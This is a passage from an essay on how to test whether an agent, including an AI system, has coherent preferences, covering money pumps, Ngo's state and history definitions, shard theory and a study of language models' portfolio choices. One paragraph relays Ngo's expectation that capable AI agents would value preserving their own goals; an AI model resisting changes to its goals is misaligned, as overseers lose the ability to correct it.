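Banning reasons that merely mention the alternative would not help much. Herb could say that Italian carmakers will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. This reason is about the companies, but it makes him reject Fiat only when the alternative is German.

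If something other than the agent's interests limits when one outcome can be split into two, someone has to explain why the agent should ignore a difference it cares about. The explanation can't come from consistency alone. The explanation may also vary between cultures, since what counts as cowardly does. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, and only one of them would be rational.

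Filipović does not think a money pump can supply the justification either. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for mountaineering. He pays a dealer a small amount to swap it for a trip to Rome, then pays another small amount to stay home instead. The dealer now offers mountaineering again. Staying home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and ends up with his original ticket, even though his preferences over the four finely divided outcomes are transitive.

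Broome replies that this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. The utilities in the table support his reply. If each payment costs 0.1, Maurice's position is worth 1 at the start, 1.9 after the first trade and 2.8 after the second. It drops to −0.2 when the dealer makes the third offer, before Maurice has responded, and paying brings it back to 0.7. The dealer harms Maurice by making the offer, and accepting it is Maurice's best response. Filipović answers that the dealer knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that if transitive preferences have any practical benefit, it should be protection against trades like these. The two points are compatible. Maurice makes no mistake at the third offer, but transitivity over finely divided outcomes does not protect him from losing money.

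Filipović would instead describe outcomes as things, such as a trip to Rome, that people can choose and exchange regardless of what else is on offer. He would not distinguish them by what the agent turned down. Some differences in history would still count, so a stolen hundred dollars is not the same outcome as a hundred dollars received as a gift. On this description Maurice's preferences are intransitive, and Filipović concludes that rational preferences can be intransitive. Transitivity would then be a norm only in some domains. In others, a person might do better with a simple rule, such as taking the first acceptable option, which would also keep Maurice from trading in circles.

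Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. The essay *Rational choice* proposes a different requirement, that a series of choices should never lead you to an outcome you wouldn't have picked from the full list at the start. Suppose a woman always takes the larger of two amounts of wine, but would pick one glass if offered none, one or two. If a host offers her a glass, and then a second if she accepts the first, she will end up with none or two, which violates the requirement. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples need not violate it.

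We still need a rule of individuation if we replace transitivity with this requirement. We can fault the woman only if we assume that one glass picked from a list is the same outcome as one glass followed by a refusal of the second. If they are different outcomes, her choices at the party don't conflict with her choice from the list.

### A norm or a hypothesis

A philosopher who calls Maurice irrational is saying that he ought to change his preferences. *Rational choice* says explicitly that a theory of rationality should give irrational people a reason they can recognize for changing. Someone who claims that an incoherent AI system is making a mistake by its own standards needs a norm of this kind. But a tester who wants to predict what the system will do can manage with a hypothesis about which differences affect its choices.

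For the flight agent, the hypothesis might be that it ranks flights only by price and departure time. Mamou compares the relevance claim to a scientific hypothesis about how well a model fits the world. The tester only has to find out whether the agent ignores full stops, not show that it ought to. Filipović's demand for a justification therefore has much less force against the tester than against Broome.

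If the agent's bookings contradict the hypothesis, either it cares about something else or it has no stable ranking. The tester can then propose a finer description and try it on new choices. The test can still rule out some answers. Suppose she offers the agent three flights in pairs, once with the full stop and once without, and doesn't allow ties. The six questions have 64 possible sets of answers. If the agent has one ranking and ignores the full stop, only 6 of these are possible. If it has one ranking for each way of writing the title, 36 are possible. All 64 are possible only if she also counts each flight as a different outcome depending on which flight it is paired with.

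Treating a split as a hypothesis also shows how Maurice differs from Herb. If Maurice wants to avoid being a coward, he should choose other frightening activities, such as skydiving, over staying home, and he should stay home when the alternative is merely dull. If he objects instead to the silliness of watching a documentary about mountains, he should stay home when his television is broken. Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen predicts nothing about any other pair of shares, but his theory about the war, however foolish, predicts that he will also prefer other German carmakers to Italian ones.

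We can investigate the flight agent's full stop in the same way. If the agent uses it to guess the traveler's country, the bookings should agree once both requests state the country. If the agent cares about the full stop itself, the bookings should still differ.

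## States, histories and the timing of choices

If the flight agent books a morning flight in March and an evening flight in April for the same request, it may have inconsistent preferences or it may have changed its mind. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can't distinguish these cases, because they cover only the preferences an agent holds at one moment. They also concern hypothetical choices among mutually exclusive outcomes. Once one outcome happens, the agent can value the others differently without violating the axioms. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo gives the example of someone who cares less about other prizes after winning a million dollars. But a tester watches real choices over days or months, and needs a definition of coherence that applies to them.

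Ngo was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, who argued that incoherent behavior wastes resources in ways that are easy to spot. Yudkowsky concluded that a process strong enough to remove this waste should produce agents in which we can't predict any incoherence. To assess this claim, Ngo proposed two definitions of coherent behavior.

### Two definitions

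Under the state definition, outcomes are world states and each action is a lottery over the states it might lead to. An agent's behavior is coherent if one fixed assignment of values to states explains every choice it makes. The agent also has to look ahead, so the total value V of a state s is the state's own value r(s) plus the expected value of the best course of action from there:

V(s) = r(s) + max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

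Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The equation is a Bellman equation, a standard tool in reinforcement learning. An agent that satisfies it ignores the past, except as evidence about its present situation or its future.

Under the history definition, outcomes are whole world histories, and each action is a lottery over histories. The agent may respond to the past in any way. Shah's construction then applies, so no series of choices can be incoherent.

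Ngo compares the definitions using an agent that pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. The money stands for anything the agent values. Under the history definition, the agent may like histories in which it travels in a circle. Since Yudkowsky uses this trip as an example of incoherence, he can't have meant the history definition. But no theorem requires an agent's utility function to be about states, and Ngo knew of no compelling argument that highly optimized agents would care about states rather than histories.

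### Ten policies out of twenty-seven

We can calculate how much the state definition rules out in this example. Suppose each day the agent can stay where it is or pay $50 to move to either of the other two cities. A fixed policy assigns one destination to each city, regardless of the date or how the agent got there. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such policies.

The tester assumes that the agent receives a daily reward r, which can be any number, for the city it is in. The agent values tomorrow's rewards and costs at a fraction γ of today's, the next day's at γ², and so on. (Ngo assumes no discounting, but discounting keeps the totals finite.) The utility of a course of action is

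U = Σ γᵗ × [r(city on day t) − 50 if the agent moves on day t]

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total from any starting city.

If the agent moves to another city and stays there, it pays $50 today and gains the difference between the two cities' daily rewards from tomorrow. Those gains are worth γ/(1 − γ) times the daily difference. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 9, so moving is worthwhile if the new city is better by more than $50/9, or about $5.56 a day. Suppose San Francisco is worth $0 a day, San Jose $5 and Berkeley $10. An agent in San Francisco should move to Berkeley, because it gains $90 for a $50 fare. An agent in San Jose should stay, because it would gain only $45 by moving to Berkeley.

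No policy that travels in a circle can be optimal. If the agent stayed in whichever city on the circle has the highest reward, it would get that reward every day and pay no fares. An agent that keeps circling never gets a higher daily reward, and it pays $50 a day in fares.

Detours can't be optimal either. Suppose a policy takes the agent from San Francisco to San Jose and then to Berkeley, where it stays. Leaving San Jose for Berkeley is worthwhile only if Berkeley has the higher reward. The agent should therefore go straight from San Francisco to Berkeley, which saves a fare and gets it there a day sooner.

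| Policy | Number | Can be optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in every city | 1 | Yes |
| Stay in two cities, and move from the other to one of them | 6 | Yes |
| Stay in one city, and move straight there from the others | 3 | Yes |
| Take a detour to the city where it stays | 6 | No |
| Shuttle between two cities, whatever it does in the other | 9 | No |
| Go round all three cities | 2 | No |

Ten of the 27 policies can be optimal. Of the other 17, eleven contain a cycle and six take a detour. This result depends on the fare being positive. If travel were free and the agent liked all three cities equally, all 27 policies would be optimal.

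### When preferences change

Ngo raises three problems for the state definition. One is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function. People sometimes choose to change what they want, and blackmail or brain damage can change it for them. Ngo doesn't expect this to matter much for a very intelligent AI system, because he expects more capable agents to put more value on keeping their utility functions. An agent with no power loses nothing if its goals change, but an agent that could arrange the world perfectly would see any change as a risk with no possible benefit.

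Block and Barnett, in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, raise a similar problem for people. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A makes the three choices at different times, and their tastes may have changed in between. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout each series of trades. That assumption is reasonable in an argument about which preferences are rational, but a tester who sees only the trades has to find out whether it is true.

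In the three-city example, we can represent changing tastes by letting the rewards depend on the date. Any single path can then be optimal. Suppose the agent is in San Francisco on Monday and gets $200 for being in San Jose on Tuesday, $200 for being in Berkeley on Wednesday and $200 for being in San Francisco on Thursday. With γ = 0.9, each reward is worth $180 on the day before, which is more than the $50 fare, so the agent should go round the circle.

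But the agent still can't do best by going round the circle from every city on the same day. Let W(F), W(J) and W(B) be the best totals it could get from tomorrow onwards if it woke up in San Francisco, San Jose or Berkeley, discounted to today. Moving is at least as good as staying in all three cities only if

W(J) − W(F) ≥ 50

W(B) − W(J) ≥ 50

W(F) − W(B) ≥ 50

The left-hand sides add up to 0 and the right-hand sides to 150, so the three conditions can't all hold. The same reasoning excludes shuttling between two cities. It also excludes detours, since an agent that goes from San Francisco to San Jose rather than Berkeley needs W(J) to be at least W(B), but to then leave San Jose for Berkeley it needs W(B) to be higher by 50. So on any given date the agent is limited to the same ten patterns as before, though dated rewards let it switch patterns from one date to the next.

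A tester who follows one traveler can't exploit this result, because the traveler is in only one city each day. If the traveler is a computer program, the tester can start three copies in different cities on the same date. If the traveler is human, the tester can offer tickets for a future date. A commenter in *a confusion about preference orderings* describes a person who likes green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap every Saturday and Monday. Nobody is exploiting this person, because each swap gets them the shirt they prefer that day.

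Now suppose the same person, thinking only about next Monday, prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. A dealer can offer tickets for Monday's shirt. The person swaps a red ticket for a yellow one, swaps that for a green one, and pays $1 to get the red ticket back. The change of taste at weekends does not explain this loss, because all the tickets are for Monday.

The swaps still happen one after another, so the person's view of Monday could change between them. Offering every trade at once would avoid this. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that a money pump of this kind faces objections parallel to those against the usual version. According to those objections, an agent can escape exploitation without giving up its irrational preferences.

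### Which kind of constancy?

A tester who assumes stable preferences also has to decide what should stay the same. Suppose she asks someone three questions about money:

| Question | Asked on | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | $100 on 1 January | $110 on 8 January |
| B | 1 January | $100 on 29 January | $110 on 5 February |
| C | 29 January | $100 on 29 January | $110 on 5 February |

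Economists call a person's choices stationary if delaying both payments equally doesn't change the choice, so that A and B get the same answer. They are time consistent if the person sticks to earlier plans, so that B and C get the same answer. They are time invariant if only the delay from the day of asking matters, so that A and C get the same answer. Any two of these properties imply the third.

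Which of the eight possible sets of answers count as coherent depends on how the outcomes are described. If an outcome is an amount of money on a calendar date, questions B and C offer the same outcomes, and a person with fixed preferences must answer them alike. That leaves four sets. If an outcome is an amount after a certain delay, the answers to A and C must match instead, which leaves a different four. If the outcome also includes the date of the question, all eight are allowed. Only two remain if the tester requires all three answers to match.

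The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency, unlike stationarity, has some intuitive appeal. He describes a drinker whose preferences about wine violate stationarity, even though the drinker never disagrees with their future self about whether to have wine on day 10. A tester who treated every violation of stationarity as incoherence would fail this drinker because their plans depend on the day.

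Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments that measured the three properties separately. At least half of his subjects were time consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. The other quarter kept to their plans even though their attitude to waiting varied with the date. About half of the time-inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. In terms of the table, they answered A and B alike but changed their answer by the time of C, so a tester who asked questions only on 1 January would have missed the inconsistency.

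The direction of changes in people's choices might help separate changing tastes from a more systematic inconsistency. The lecture notes *Time Preferences* suggest that shifts in taste should be random. Someone who had a salad yesterday might want a burger today and a salad next week, while someone else wants the reverse. The notes contrast this with an experiment in which 60 percent of thirsty people took juice immediately rather than twice as much five minutes later. When the choice was between juice in 20 minutes and twice as much in 25, only 30 percent took the smaller amount. Random changes in taste would not easily produce such a large difference in one direction.

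Learning can, however, produce changes that all go the same way. Suppose a woman books a restaurant table for every Friday. On four Fridays out of five she turns out to be tired, and staying in is better by 1 unit of utility. On the fifth she feels lively, and going out is better by 10. When she books, the expected advantage of going out is 1/5 × 10 − 4/5 × 1 = 1.2, so she is right to reserve a table, and if she can cancel for free, booking is better still. On the day, she cancels four times out of five, so all her changes are from going out to staying in. Her utility function hasn't changed, but she knows more on Friday than she did when she booked. Before judging the cancellations incoherent, a tester would need to know what she had learned.

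If preferences really do change, the tester has to decide how long they last. The economists Meier and Sprenger point out that unstable preferences about time would have to be measured again in every period. Short periods also weaken a coherence test, because choices from different periods can no longer conflict. A tester who allows new preferences every day can compare only choices from the same day.

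Passing a test over a longer period doesn't prove that tastes are stable either. In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei study people who plan their consumption of a single good while their tastes change. Some plan naively, as though their tastes will stay the same, and others anticipate the change. Selden and Wei give conditions under which both methods lead to the same plan, which an unchanging utility function would also produce. In those cases, a tester could wrongly assume that the person's tastes are stable and still predict consumption correctly.

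### Goals that depend on the past

Ngo thinks a more important problem is that defining outcomes as states excludes reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world shows whether she has succeeded, because by the final year the records from earlier years may be missing or falsified. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and who would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

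Ngo thinks most people have preferences like these, because they care about acting virtuously or following moral rules as well as about results. He also mentions Eric Drexler's proposal to build AI as a collection of services that use limited time and resources. A limit on the total time a service takes concerns its history, not any single state.

One could object that the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present contains all the information about the past. Ngo answers that our expectations about AI shouldn't depend on such low-level physics. Besides, if every state did contain its whole history, preferences over states would have the same problems as preferences over histories.

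The musician example shows how a tester could mistake such a goal for incoherence. Suppose a song has an E after the first C and a G after the second. If the tester defines the state as just the current note, the musician seems to prefer E to G after the first C and G to E after the second. This apparent inconsistency disappears if the state also includes the position in the song.

In the three-city example, adding a history of just two successive cities can remove the restriction completely. If the reward may depend on the agent's move as well as its current city, all 27 policies can be optimal, including those that send the agent in a circle. The same was true under Skalse and colleagues' penalties of 0 and −1. Here the rewards also have to cover the fares, so to make a given policy optimal, the agent gets $51 for each move the policy prescribes, $1 for staying where the policy prescribes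 staying, and nothing otherwise.

### States that never recur

Ngo also points out that an agent never returns to exactly the same state, if only because it remembers what happened in between. Every choice is therefore between different states, so the state definition, taken literally, rules out no more behavior than the history definition. We usually ignore such differences. Ngo would call someone's preferences incoherent if they refused an ice cream and accepted the same offer a second later, even though only the second ice cream comes with a memory of refusing the first. But the axioms allow an agent to care immensely about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

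The trip is wasteful because the agent loses money, not because it returns to exactly where it started. According to *a confusion about preference orderings*, if the state includes everything the agent cares about, an agent that gets back to the same state has lost nothing, however many times it has gone round. To represent a loss, the state must include the agent's money. An agent that leaves San Francisco with $200 and returns with $50 is in a different state. Each move costs it $50, so its path is a descending spiral rather than a circle.

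The tester can therefore accept that no state recurs and still criticize the trip, if she assumes that the agent prefers being in San Francisco with $200 to being there with $50, and that nothing else about the journey makes up for the difference. This assumption restricts the agent's utility function. Her observations of the trip don't prove it, because an agent that enjoyed traveling would behave the same way.

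Memories are harder to exclude than television static because they carry information. Suppose the agent lives in San Francisco, which is worth $10 a day, and has never been to San Jose, which is equally likely to be worth $40 a day or nothing. With γ = 0.9, staying in San Francisco for ever is worth $100. If the agent goes to San Jose and finds it good, staying there is worth $400 from the day it arrives. If San Jose is bad, the agent should pay $50 to go home, and its total from the day it arrives is −50 + 0.9 × 100 = $40. The average of the two is $220, so the visit is worth

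10 − 50 + 0.9 × 220 = $158

The agent should go, and half the time it will come straight back, $100 poorer. A tester who counts only cities as outcomes would see it going back and forth between two cities, which no optimal policy does. Ngo argues that to avoid this mistake, we have to count the agent's memories as part of the state. The tester can do this without excusing every trip. If San Jose doesn't change, wanting to learn about it can explain one visit, but an agent that remembers that visit has no reason to make a second.

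An agent might also care about the past for its own sake. Suppose the fruit trader refuses the last trade in the circle because he could once have kept his apple for free, and he hates the thought of paying to get it back. Gustafsson argues that this is irrational. By the last offer, the trader can no longer keep the apple for free, so the lost chance is a sunk cost. Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them, and he thinks it requires indifference here. An earlier plan gives the trader no reason to refuse either, unless he still has his reasons for making it. Gustafsson acknowledges that these limits go beyond a purely formal theory of choice.

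His argument is about opportunities the trader has lost, so it needn't apply to the author or the musician, who care about what happened earlier rather than what else they could have chosen. A tester can accept his restriction and still let the agent care whether anyone read the book last year. But if she wants to predict an AI system's behavior, she shouldn't assume that it ignores sunk costs just because it ought to. A system trained to keep its commitments may well refuse trades because of an old plan.

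### Between states and histories

Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky's claim could be both true and informative only if outcomes were classified by the features humans consider important, excluding features that extend over time. Since the axioms don't supply these categories, he proposed replacing formal coherence with Shah's openly subjective idea of goal-directedness for predicting behavior. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the post's overall argument.

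His conclusion is too pessimistic if the aim is to test one agent rather than to predict how all advanced agents will behave. Instead of ignoring the past or admitting all of it, a tester can name in advance the features that may matter and add only those to the state. For the author's book, it is enough to add whether any year so far has passed without a reader, and for the musician, the position in the song.

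Suppose the tester adds a list of the cities the traveler has visited so far, including its starting city. The daily reward may now depend on this list as well as on the current city. An agent that wants to see all three cities can go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and then home, for a total of $150. But once all three cities are on the list, the list can't change, and the agent faces the original problem with its ten possible policies. None of those policies allows more than one further move, so the agent can return home from Berkeley but can't leave again.

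If the reward depends only on the city, an agent that starts in San Francisco has three possible courses: stay, move to San Jose for good, or move to Berkeley for good. Adding the list raises the number to eleven. The agent can stay at home, visit one city and either remain there or return, or visit both cities in either order and finish in any of the three. A second trip round the circle would still count against it. If the tester added the full route instead of the list, the agent could go round any number of times, because the fourth visit to San Jose would be a different outcome from the third.

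The tester can make a similar compromise with dates by adding the day of the week to the state but not the calendar date. The person with the shirts may then prefer green on Saturday and red on Monday, but has to prefer the same color every Monday.

She also needs to settle the list of features before she sees the results. If she adds a feature whenever the agent fails, she will end up with the history definition, under which the agent passes every test. An unexpected result can still suggest a feature to test on new choices, as with the flight agent's full stop.

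If the traveler goes round the circle a second time, the tester may suspect that it enjoys the circuit itself. A commenter in *a confusion about preference orderings* suggests offering the agent choices about whether to go round in some future period. The tester could offer it three plans for next month, two at a time: one round trip, two round trips, or staying home. If it pays to switch from one trip to two, from two to none, and from none to one, its love of travel doesn't explain the payments.

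## Whether context belongs to the outcome

The context of a choice includes its wording, the order of the options, the other options, and any task or role a user has assigned to the agent. As with dates and past events, a tester has to decide how much of this belongs in the outcome. The decision matters for AI systems because some researchers expect a trained system's goals to depend on context.

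They base this on shard theory, a hypothesis by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner about how people, and perhaps AI systems, acquire values. Pope and Turner think a value is an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts, which they call a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley research center where Turner worked, uses friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward center responds, and the brain reinforces the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. LessWrong's *Shard Theory* applies the same account to AI agents trained by reinforcement learning. If a computation in the network leads to a reward, training makes the network more likely to repeat it on similar inputs.

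Shards can also link up. In an example from the overview *Shard Theory*, a child reaches for a red lollipop whenever one is in view. If crying happens to bring a lollipop into view, the reward reinforces the crying as well as the reaching.

In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope discussed whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly maximize one utility function or have a mishmash of desires that different contexts activate. A coherence test can't distinguish these two possibilities if context is part of the outcome.

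### One utility function for every context

Suppose an agent has a different value u_c in each context c, and always picks the outcome o with the highest u_c(o). We can define a single utility function over pairs of outcomes and contexts:

U(o, c) = u_c(o)

All the options in a given choice share the same context, so the option with the highest u_c also has the highest U. The agent therefore maximizes the single utility function U in every context, however many values it has.

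Suppose the agent that books Dr Lee's flights picks the cheap morning flight for holidays and the expensive evening flight for work trips. U assigns 1 to "morning flight, holiday" and "evening flight, work trip", and 0 to the other two pairs. We could multiply both utilities for work trips by 100, or add 10 to them, without changing any booking, because the agent never has to choose between a flight on a holiday and a flight on a work trip. We can set the zero and unit of utility separately for each context, so the bookings don't show whether getting the preferred flight matters more to the agent for work trips or for holidays.

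*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), a forum post, defines a strongly coherent system as one that approximately maximizes a single fixed utility function over states. Its pseudonymous author, DragonGod, labels the post low-confidence speculation and thinks that animals are not strongly coherent and that AI systems trained by current methods are unlikely to be. A commenter replied that a language model trained only to predict text may be strongly coherent. The commenter suggested that the model's utility function in each context concerns only its next output, and that what it does in one context doesn't interfere with what it does in another. The two could agree about every output of such a model and still disagree about whether it is coherent, because the commenter allows the utility function to vary with context and DragonGod doesn't.

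The post also quotes Turner, who describes utility as a measuring stick that is useful in some situations. Using the stick can keep someone who cares about dogs and diamonds from wasting resources that could have produced more of both. But Turner denies that he therefore uses one utility function in all contexts. If outcomes include the context, he does use one, and so does everyone else. The claim that an agent has one set of goals and the claim that its goals vary with context predict different choices only if the tester leaves at least some of the context out of the outcomes.

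### Four effects of context

To decide what to leave out, it helps to ask why the context makes a difference. The flight agent might treat work trips differently for any of these reasons:

| Effect of the context | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| It changes what an option brings about | Before work trips, Dr Lee has a breakfast meeting and would miss the morning flight | Cancel the meeting |
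| It informs the agent | The agent guesses that an employer is paying | Say who is paying |
| It changes the agent's priorities | The agent cares less about price on work trips, even when all the facts are the same | State all the facts and see whether the difference remains |
| It is irrelevant to the choice | The agent takes the first flight on the list, and the business website lists evening flights first | Reverse the list |

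An agent that always wants to get Dr Lee to the destination cheaply and on time would respond to both the meeting and the employer, so responding to them is not evidence against unified goals.

A change in priorities counts against unified goals if the tester has said beforehand what the goals are supposed to be about and can rule out a more general goal behind the change. For example, the agent may aim to do whatever its users want, and infer from the words "work trip" that the user wants comfort, as business travelers usually do. To check, the tester could tell the agent that Dr Lee wants the cheapest flight on every trip. If it still books the evening flight for work, the goal of pleasing Dr Lee doesn't explain the difference.

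The order of the list is harder to classify. An agent that is indifferent between two flights loses nothing by taking the first one listed. If the order overrides a clear preference, the agent isn't choosing consistently by its goals for flights, but that is no reason to think it has a second set of goals.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, draw a related distinction between two ways context can affect choice. In their framework, an agent attends to some properties of the options and picks the option whose properties it likes best. The context may change which properties the agent attends to, as when a different description of the same options leads to a different choice. Or the agent may care about a property that involves the context, such as whether an option breaks a local social norm, in which case it can have the same priorities in every context.

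An agent's choices alone may not show which property it cares about. Schwarz imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea, where the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We would predict the same choices if this person cared only about cup color. A tester can separate the two explanations by serving coffee in a blue cup, and can test the effect of context in the same way, by changing one feature at a time.

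### The last apple

The other options on offer are also part of the context. In another of Sen's examples, a dinner guest takes an apple when the fruit basket holds two, but takes nothing when it holds only one, because taking the last apple would be rude. Removing an apple she didn't take changes her choice from an apple to nothing. This violates a condition that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that if you choose something from a set of options, you should also choose it from any smaller set that still includes it. (This is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.)

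The guest can have the same priorities both times, since taking the last apple leaves none for anyone else. If the tester distinguishes "an apple, with one left" from "an apple, with none left", the violation disappears. Broome's rule would allow this distinction if leaving none for others is a good reason to decline. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that we can't determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms.

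The available options can also provide information. A restaurant customer orders chicken when the menu lists only steak and chicken, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. He may take the frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen cooks well enough to make a good steak. If so, he should order steak from the shorter menu too once someone tells him the chef is excellent.

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) let an agent rank the options differently for different menus. Any pattern of choices can then be explained, so they propose counting the fewest rankings needed to explain the agent's choices. They prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. With ten options there are 1,013 menus of two or more, yet nine rankings can explain any choices from them. As the number of options grows, the proportion of possible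 patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. Explaining an agent's choices among many options with only two or three rankings would therefore be a substantial finding.

Describing the restaurant customer's choices takes two rankings, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. But counting rankings can make a simple pattern look complicated. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, describing her choices from ten slices takes four rankings, although one ranking and a rule about not looking greedy would also do. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method is crude, and note that the explanation of the customer's choices is appealing partly because it is so easy to say when each ranking applies. A tester of shard theory likewise needs to say in advance which contexts activate which shard, because two shards with opposite preferences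 can explain any choice between two options after the fact.

### Paying to switch and switch back

Changing priorities can cost an agent money. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a license for either a drawing program or a spreadsheet, and the agent can swap one for the other for $1. The agent does the company's accounts on Monday and its design work on Tuesday. It starts with the drawing license, pays $1 on Monday to get the spreadsheet, and pays $1 on Tuesday to swap back. It ends up with its original license and $2 less.

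If the agent wanted the spreadsheet in order to do the accounts, this isn't a loss, because it paid for a day's use. But perhaps it needs neither program on those two days and cares only about which license the company will have for the rest of the year. While it does the accounts it prefers the spreadsheet for that purpose, and while it does design work it prefers the drawing program. Suppose the preferred license is worth $3, either for each day or for the rest of the year. The agent would then value the possible plans as follows, after fees:

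| Monday's license | Tuesday's license | Fees | Wants the right tool each day | Cares about the final license, during accounts | Cares about the final license, during design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Drawing | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spreadsheet | Drawing | 2 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Spreadsheet | Spreadsheet | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Drawing | Spreadsheet | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

The round trip is the best plan for an agent that wants the right tool each day. For an agent that cares about the final license, the round trip is worse, by the standards of both roles, than keeping the drawing license. Such an agent still makes the trip if it doesn't foresee on Monday what it will want on Tuesday.

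The tester can't distinguish these agents by watching the trades, but before Monday she can ask them to choose between whole plans. She offers the round trip for $2 or keeping the drawing license and paying nothing, and asks once in each role. The agent that wants the right tool picks the round trip both times, and the agent that cares about the final license picks the drawing license both times.

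The answers could also differ between roles. Suppose that in each role, the agent wants its preferred license on both days. When doing accounts, it values the round trip at 3 − 2 = 1 and keeping the drawing license at 0, so it picks the round trip. When doing design work, it values them at 1 and 6, so it keeps the drawing license.

This agent wastes money too, though less obviously. If it kept the drawing license on Monday and swapped to the spreadsheet on Tuesday, each role would still have its preferred license for one day, but the fees would be only $1. That plan is worth 2 by either role's values, and the round trip is worth 1. Foresight doesn't help, because on Tuesday the agent is doing design work and has no reason to pay for a spreadsheet. To save the dollar, it would have to commit to a compromise between its two values. A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* suggests that growing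 coherence in an agent might look like this, with shards learning not to interfere with one another without the agent ever becoming a utility maximizer in every context.

The tester can therefore include the context in which the agent will use an outcome and leave out the context in which it chooses. "A spreadsheet during accounts" is then a different outcome from "a spreadsheet during design work", but the agent must rank whole plans the same way whichever role it is in when she asks. The agent that wants the right tool each day passes. The other two fail if she asks them to choose between the drawing program on both days and the spreadsheet on both days, since each picks the spreadsheet when asked during accounts and the drawing program when asked during design work.

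### Portfolios, labels and wording

An option's label and a question's wording are among the easiest features to leave out of the outcome, because they rarely affect what the agent gets. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested how much these features affect choices between investments. They showed twelve language models pairs of portfolios, labeled A and B, with each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The models had to answer with a single token, the unit in which a language model produces text.

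A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then

P(A) / P(B) = exp((s_A − s_B) / τ)

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Economists use the same formula for people whose choices are partly random, with utilities in place of the scores. They have to estimate a person's utilities from many choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly for the seven models whose weights are public. For the other five, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

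The formula lets us treat the scores as utilities within one question. It doesn't guarantee that a portfolio will have the same utility in the next question, so Buchanan and Foster used six diagnostics, each with a maximum score of 1:

| Diagnostic | What a perfect score requires | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model puts all its probability on the labels on offer | 0.758–1.000 |
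| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk gets the higher probability | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios never form a cycle | 0.857–1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the odds pass through even | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

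The models did well on the diagnostics that concern return and risk. Eleven of the twelve scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. They did much worse when the change should have made no difference. Nine scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they nearly always picked the same label when the portfolios were identical.

The high scores depend partly on a restriction that removes the effect of the labels. Buchanan and Foster asked each question again with the labels swapped, and for most of the diagnostics they used only the part of the score gap that followed the portfolio. Suppose A scores 3 more than B before the swap and 1 less than B after it. The portfolio first labeled A then has an advantage of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the label A has an advantage of (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Transitivity therefore describes the choices the models would make without the label's advantage.

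The paper's appendix contradicts its claim that the label matters only when the portfolios are identical. For the seven models with public weights, the label never determined the choice in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. But it determined the choice in 14.0 percent of comparisons where the model had to trade return against risk, and in 42.0 percent where the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility. The 14.0 percent is more worrying, because when two portfolios are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the model chooses.

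The low scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives are weaker evidence against stable goals. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that adding the third portfolio changes the odds by a factor of about 15. If the odds fall from 300:1 to 20:1, the model still nearly always picks the same portfolio, whereas Sen's guest changed her choice.

Buchanan and Foster's estimates also help to separate a label effect from a change in priorities. They model the score gap as

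s_A − s_B = α + κ(Δμ − βΔR)

where Δμ is the difference in expected return and ΔR the difference in the average squared return, which rises with risk. The number β measures how much the model dislikes risk, κ how strongly its scores respond to the portfolios, and α the advantage of the label A. A pure label effect changes α and leaves β alone, whereas a change in β is a change in priorities.

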